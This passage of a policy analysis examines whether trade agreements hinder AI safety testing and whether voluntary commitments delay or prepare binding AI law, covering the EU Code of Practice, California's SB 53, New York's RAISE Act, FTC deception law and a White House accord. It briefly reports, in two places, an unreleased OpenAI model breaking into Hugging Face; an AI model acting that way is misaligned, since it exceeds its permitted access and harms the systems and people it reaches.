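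The evidence is weak. Both main results were significant only at the 10% level, meaning a result that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if the provisions had no effect. They lost significance when the researchers added the provisions' values from earlier or later years as a check. The trade data end in 2020, before companies sold frontier models in any quantity, and the industries counted as intensive users of AI include real estate and paper products.

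Even if the 12% is right, the study measures trade, not how companies behave. Sisto and van der Marel give some reason to think that soft wording helps governments coordinate when both sides gain, which is much easier than restraining a company.

### Tariff pressure over digital rules

A government that regulates American technology companies may face US tariffs even if it has not broken a trade agreement. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US trade representative investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

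In July 2026, American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump announced one on 24 July, after the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants* quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, calling measures under the Digital Markets Act "de facto forced technology transfer". A government that demanded access to a frontier model could expect the same accusation.

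Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from European countries planning taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Greer's office has also raised the possibility of fees or restrictions on European service companies, and Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that it named the French AI developer Mistral among them.

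These disputes concern competition, online content and tax, so they are only indirect evidence of how Washington would respond to a safety rule. It might treat a test for biological weapons risks differently from a fine on a search engine. But the administration has shown that it can act under Section 301. On 25 November 2026 Greer's office proposed tariffs on goods from 14 economies, including up to 15% on goods from the European Union, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). That case concerned excess factory capacity, not AI, but officials elsewhere will have noticed that an investigation opened in March led to proposed tariffs in under nine months.

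### A worked declaration

Suppose Canada wants to examine large AI models before companies sell them there, and wants its examiners to see the code that trains them. Officials worry that an American developer would invoke Article 19.16. A declaration to remove that worry would need at least the following points:

1. The agreement does not prevent its members from regulating AI to protect public safety.
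2. An examination of an individual model before its release is a "specific" examination, even if the law requires one for every model above a stated size.
3. Testing a model through an interface is not access to source code, and members may require access to weights on the same terms as code.
4. Each government decides for itself which risks make an examination necessary.
5. Examiners and outside auditors must keep what they see confidential.
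6. Members will not retaliate against an examination that meets these conditions.

The second point matters most legally, because it interprets the word that would decide a dispute. The fourth has a precedent in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries including China and Japan. Khorana and Mahate quote its footnotes, in which the parties affirm that the necessity of a public policy behind certain data restrictions "shall be decided by the implementing Party". They regard this as a weakness, since a government could use it to disguise protectionism. The confidentiality condition would limit that abuse a little, and a requirement to treat domestic and foreign developers alike would limit it more. Developing countries asked for the sixth point at Doha but didn't get it.

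Several bodies could adopt something like this text, with different effects:

| Body | Rule it could interpret | Votes needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA's joint commission | Source-code clause | All three governments | The United States must agree |
| CPTPP's commission | Source-code clause | Consensus of its members | The clause doesn't protect American owners of software |
| WTO ministers | TRIPS and the agreement on technical barriers | Consensus in practice | Any member can block it |
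| UN General Assembly | None | Majority | It can't speak for the parties to a trade agreement |

The USMCA commission is the best legal fit, because its interpretations bind any panel that hears a dispute under the agreement. A WTO declaration could also affect rulings, though this is less certain. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled on Indonesia's challenge to an American ban on clove cigarettes. Another ministerial text adopted at Doha had stated that exporters should normally get at least six months to adapt to a new product rule. The Appellate Body treated that text as a later agreement on what the treaty meant, and found that the United States had broken the treaty by allowing three months. It was more definite about the status of this text than it later was about the declaration on medicines.

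Canada's decision depends on the same comparison as a health ministry's, *S > q × R*. Suppose officials value the examinations at $300 million a year and think retaliation would cost $2 billion. If the chance of retaliation is 20%, the expected loss is $400 million and they drop the bill. If a declaration lowers the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $200 million and they go ahead. But the United States can impose tariffs under its own law without a panel's permission. A declaration it had signed might lower *q* to 10%, while one adopted over its objections might leave *q* at 20% or raise it.

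The developer's decision is harder to change. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $50 million. If Canada accounts for 4% of its sales, the developer can delay the release only there, which would cost about $2 million. Even if countries with 40% of its sales passed the same law, delaying in all of them would cost $20 million. The rest of the world would get the model on the original date, with any dangers it had.

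The examination could still affect the worldwide release if the Canadian examiners found a flaw. The developer in the example expected to bear $1 billion of the harm from an accident, so if a month's work on the flaw would cut the chance of that accident by six percentage points, the work would be worth $60 million to the developer. The developer would then gain by delaying the release everywhere. So the declaration would help mainly by uncovering flaws the developer hadn't already found.

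A condition of sale also doesn't cover models that a company hasn't offered for sale, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Only the government of the country where a developer trains and tests its models can easily regulate that stage. For most developers, that is the US government, and no source-code clause prevents it from inspecting American companies.

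### Objections to the trade route

WTO members would find such a declaration hard to agree on. A three-quarters majority can adopt a binding interpretation of a WTO agreement, but members have never used that power and prefer consensus. Ministers reached consensus at Doha, but in Yaoundé they couldn't renew even a suspension that an overwhelming majority wanted to keep. Members are more divided over AI than they were over that suspension.

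There is also little evidence that a declaration is needed. No government is known to have brought a WTO dispute over an AI safety rule, and the European Union passed its AI Act while bound by the WTO agreements described above. By contrast, drug companies had taken South Africa to court before the Doha declaration. If the existing exceptions already allow safety tests, a declaration would add little. Seeking one could even do harm, because opponents could argue that any examination missing from its list of permitted ones is forbidden, and a failed negotiation would give them proof that members disagree.

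Supporters of a declaration can answer that trade rules may deter governments without a dispute. If a ministry drops a requirement on its trade lawyers' advice, no dispute is recorded. Trade rules deterred governments this way on medicines, and the United States' change of position in 2023 shows that officials take the risk to regulation seriously. But deterrence should leave some evidence, such as a bill weakened for trade reasons, and nobody has documented a clear case involving AI safety tests.

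Governments' own reluctance is a more likely obstacle than trade rules. Countries that host developers want them to win, and many others fear driving away investment or losing access to the best models. Few governments have tried to make developers wait, even among those not bound by a source-code clause. By contrast, dozens of governments already wanted cheaper medicines before the Doha Declaration.

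### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct evidence would be in the drafts of AI laws. If ministries' files showed that officials had removed testing or access requirements because of a trade clause, the clause would be a real legal obstacle, and a declaration interpreting it could remove that obstacle. If officials had instead removed the requirements because they feared losing investment, there would be no legal obstacle for a declaration to remove.

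Where the files stay closed, researchers could compare countries that have accepted a source-code clause with similar ones that haven't, and check whether regulators in the first group have weaker powers to inspect models. They would need to compare each country before and after its clause took effect, since governments that sign such clauses may dislike regulation anyway. Researchers could also check whether complaints about safety tests, as distinct from taxes and competition rules, increase in the US trade representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers. An increase would show that the pressure on digital regulation was spreading to AI safety.

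Canada or Mexico could find out sooner by asking the USMCA commission to confirm that examining a model before release is a "specific" examination. If all three governments agreed, regulators would have the interpretation they needed. If the United States refused, other governments would learn that the risk came from US policy and that no declaration could remove it without US support.

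## Whether voluntary texts delay binding AI law or prepare it

Voluntary texts can become binding law. They can also displace it by giving legislators a reason to wait or companies an argument for delay. People usually support both claims with the order of events, which is weak evidence. Public alarm may have caused both a pledge and the law that followed it, and where no law followed, the bill might have failed anyway, as most bills do.

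### The European guidelines and the Code of Practice

Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an expert group published in 2019. The dates fit, since the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and it became law in 2024. But the Commission had appointed the experts, and within months of their report its incoming president promised AI legislation, so the Commission's wish to regulate may explain both texts.

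One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in 2019 that industry representatives had pushed the term "red lines" out of the guidelines. The term referred to uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as social scoring. The Act bans social scoring despite the weaker guidelines.

The Commission released the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after the AI Act had become law. The Act requires providers of these models to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act provided for a code that companies could sign to show that they were meeting these duties, which apply whether or not they sign (Kroet, 2025).

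The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese developer signed. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September, after eight lesser-known firms disappeared from the list and one joined. All the large American developers that had signed in full remained on the list.

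Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the Commission another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That overstates the pressure, since Meta refused to sign, but a company has more reason to sign a voluntary code when the body behind it can fine the company for breaking the underlying law.

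The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that in serious cases the Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, and that businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

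Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came a few weeks after leading labs disclosed cybersecurity incidents. The incidents may have influenced the questions, but the Office couldn't have sent formal requests much earlier.

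Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reads the requests as showing that the Office expects companies that refuse to sign the Code to comply with its three chapters another way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets one of the Code's commitments as a lawyer would interpret a statute, from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose. Under that commitment, a developer must decide who oversees and who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. Such close analysis suggests that the Code has practical consequences.

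In the invented example from the first section, the developer gained $40 million by skipping a month of testing. If it has annual sales of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of sales would cost it $600 million. Skipping the testing would then lose money on average if the chance of the Commission imposing the fine were more than one in fifteen, provided the Commission treated the omission as a breach.

The G7 code of conduct covers much of the same ground as the European Code, but it has no statute behind it, so the Commission can't fine anyone for ignoring it. The European Code is good evidence that a statute can give a voluntary text force, but it isn't evidence that voluntary texts lead to statutes.

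Europe has also delayed binding rules partly because voluntary texts weren't ready. Companies can show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or border control, by following voluntary technical standards. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, an amendment postponed these rules to December 2027, a delay of more than a year, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly to allow time for the standards. The amendment didn't postpone the duties on frontier models.

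### What American states made compulsory

The first companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government if they used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

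| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
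| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | Developers above the same thresholds | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. California has since created a process for validating AI auditors.

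SB 53 turned the promise that companies made at Seoul into a legal duty. A company that ignored its own safety framework used to face criticism, and now California's attorney general can sue it. But the company still writes the framework and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days, so the law wouldn't prevent it from removing a pledge to pause. Anthropic has also published a separate framework for complying with the law, so, like OpenAI, it is freer to weaken promises that appear only in its voluntary policy.

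The penalties are also small. A developer that gained $40 million by skipping its tests could pay California's maximum fine for a single violation and keep $39 million. The total cost could be higher if the state counted several violations or a lawsuit drove away customers, but that fine alone wouldn't change the decision to skip the tests.

Both governors rejected stronger rules before they signed these laws. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $30 million and a similar ban on release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and the ban was dropped.

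The duties that survived were close to what leading developers had already promised. The voluntary frameworks may therefore have made disclosure rules easier to pass while making stricter ones look excessive. But both governors might have refused a ban on release even if no company had published a framework.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Companies that make promises in the United States are already bound by Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive them.

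The FTC has applied this rule to voluntary texts. In 2011 it charged Google with breaking its own privacy promises by using Gmail customers' data to launch a social network called Buzz. It also charged Google with misrepresenting its compliance with Safe Harbor, a voluntary framework for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Google settled and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years. A year later it paid $22.5 million to settle a charge that it had violated that agreement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser.

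For a first breach of Section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order that forbids further deception and may require audits, but it generally can't fine the company. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most common way of recovering consumers' money in court. A company that breaks an order faces civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach about $53,000 per violation. At that rate, about 750 violations would cancel the $40 million gain in the example. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier order.

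The same rule could apply to the audits in the White House accord. A signatory would plainly be deceiving hospitals if it told them that an independent auditor checks its controls when it hadn't hired one. The FTC would have more trouble with a company that signed in good faith, later decided that the audits cost too much and announced that it was dropping them. A promise about the future is deceptive mainly if the company never intended to keep it, or if it lets customers go on believing it after abandoning it.

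The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A bank choosing between two models might well ask about audits, but most people who use a chatbot have probably never read the accord. The victims of an AI attack may not be customers, in which case they can't claim that the developer misled them into buying anything. The rule also punishes only companies that make specific claims, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

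Enforcement also depends on the FTC's willingness to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the federal Super Intelligence Force, which aims in part to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Crowell & Moring. He may hesitate to sue a company over an accord the president signed. State attorneys general can act under their own consumer protection laws, and SB 53 separately bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

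### The Senate bill and the White House accord

The strongest apparent case of displacement is the Senate's failure to pass an AI safety bill on 29 September 2026, the day the accord was signed at the White House. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported a deadlock hours before the signing. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

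The bill that the Senate blocked that day was a separate one from Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and, within 72 hours, report serious incidents that threatened national security. Holding back a finished model for the full 45 days would cost the developer in the example about $75 million, and the accord does not require any such delay.

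Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Republican Ted Cruz objected. Cruz said that the bill gave the board too much power, that Congress should deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that the United States was competing with China. He didn't cite the accord. By 17 September, the Senate had already blocked Republican John Kennedy's bill for an AI "kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Warner's request would almost certainly have failed even without the accord.

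The House of Representatives provides better evidence that voluntary texts displace binding law. After the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson made no commitment to legislate and praised the companies' "statement of principles" and its layers of review. Roll Call describes this as pushing back on calls for regulation. Johnson may have opposed regulation anyway, but the accord gave him something to offer in its place. The same day, Republican senator Thom Tillis supported the view that voluntary rules can harden into law, seeing the meeting as the start of a process in which the companies' own rules might inform state legislatures.

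Congress was also considering binding duties similar to the accord's before the companies signed it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer of 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The accord can't have inspired this earlier bill. The companies may have promised the less demanding parts of what they expected Congress to require, which would fit the view that voluntary texts displace binding law. Or both texts may have drawn on ideas already circulating.

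A federal law can displace stronger rules too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version of the House proposal that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on audits, transparency and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed overriding only weaker state laws. Her new version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

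The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. If no binding AI law passes in 2027, a veto or the threat of one would explain it at least as well as the accord.

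Binding law can also fail to cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the government order that a dangerous system be slowed or stopped, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack met neither condition.

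### What companies ask legislators for

Some companies have tried to use voluntary texts in place of binding ones. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have met California's legal requirements by choosing to sign one. SB 53 became law without such a general exemption.

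Mistral signed a petition in July 2025 asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act, and announced the same month that it would sign the Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that 40 large businesses supported the petition. According to Mascellino, Greg Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI. In 2025, he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state AI regulation and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

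Other companies have supported binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for regulation while Trump and Congress showed no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). These calls suggest that the companies did not want the accord only as a substitute for law.

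The two-developer game gives a commercial reason for such calls, because both developers gain from a rule that forces both to test, even if each would skip the tests without one. Company heads can therefore sincerely want regulation and still compete hard until it arrives. But a general call for regulation carries little risk for a developer when Congress is unlikely to act, and a single federal law might be cheaper to comply with than many state laws. A company's public support for a particular bill is much better evidence that it wants regulation. According to AP, it is still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

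### The UN Guiding Principles and due-diligence laws

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have existed long enough to show how a voluntary text can both delay binding law and prepare it. Governments had earlier declined to adopt a UN draft that would have put human rights duties directly on companies. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, wrote a non-binding alternative, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. Under the Principles, companies should look for harm and put it right in their supply chains as well as their own operations, a process called due diligence.

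In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for foreign brands. Four years later France passed a duty of vigilance law. It requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. A court can order a company to comply, and victims can sue for damages. France's Constitutional Council struck down the law's fines because legislators had defined the duties too vaguely to support a penalty. Drafters often keep non-binding texts vague to win agreement, which makes it harder to attach fines to the same words later.

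In 2016 the German government announced that it would consider a law if fewer than half of companies with more than 500 employees were voluntarily carrying out due diligence by 2020. Surveys found that under a fifth were, and Germany passed a law in 2021. This case gives direct evidence that the voluntary stage affected the decision to legislate, because the government had said beforehand how it would respond to the result.

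The European Union adopted a directive in 2024, thirteen years after the Principles. It covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, allowed fines of up to 5% of turnover and set common rules on civil liability. In December 2025, before any company had to comply, EU negotiators agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop the common liability rules and delay compliance until 2029. Businesses had complained about the cost and about foreign competitors, as AI developers do.

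At the UN, the Guiding Principles worked against binding law. In 2014 Ecuador and South Africa proposed negotiating a treaty on companies and human rights. The Human Rights Council approved the talks by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions, and the United States and the EU's members on the Council voted against. Opponents argued that a treaty process would undermine the Principles. More than a decade later there is no treaty, though the governments that opposed the talks might have resisted one even without the Principles.

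Rana Plaza probably did more than the Principles to get the French law passed, but the Principles gave legislators a ready-made duty to put in it. The American state laws on AI look similar, since much of their content comes from companies' frameworks. Even so, the French law came six years after the Principles.

### A comparison that could settle it

Researchers could test whether voluntary texts delay or prepare binding law by comparing provisions that the accord covers, such as audits and board oversight, with provisions it leaves out, such as liability, shutdown orders and government access before release. Legislators were already discussing both kinds before September 2026. Elections, new incidents and changes in public opinion should affect both, so researchers could look for a remaining difference in which provisions become law. Comparing places with and without voluntary texts would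 be misleading, because governments and companies tend to write such texts when a law already looks likely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that legislative committees approved 10 of 20 audit bills and 4 of 20 liability bills in the year before the accord, and 12 of 20 audit bills and 8 of 20 liability bills in the year after. The approval rate rose by 10 percentage points for audit bills and 20 for liability bills, so the accord may have held audit bills back by about 10 points. If the rate for audit bills had instead risen by 30 points, the accord would seem to have helped them. But companies probably accepted audits because they found them tolerable, and that could make audit bills easier to pass regardless of the accord. Researchers would therefore have to check whether approval rates for the two kinds of bill were changing at a similar pace before the accord.

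Letters and testimony would add evidence about motive. If the signatories' lobbyists cite the accord when they argue against audit bills, they are using it to displace legislation, whether or not legislators listen. If a senator withdraws support for a bill and cites the accord as the reason, that comes much closer to showing that the accord weakened support for it. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report around the beginning of February 2027 and could recommend putting the accord's measures into law.

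Congress or a state could also copy the German approach and announce what it will do if the voluntary text fails. For example, it could pass an audit requirement that takes effect only if the accord's signatories haven't published an independent auditor's findings by a fixed date. The signatories would then have a reason to keep their promise, and nobody would have to guess later whether the promise had delayed the law.
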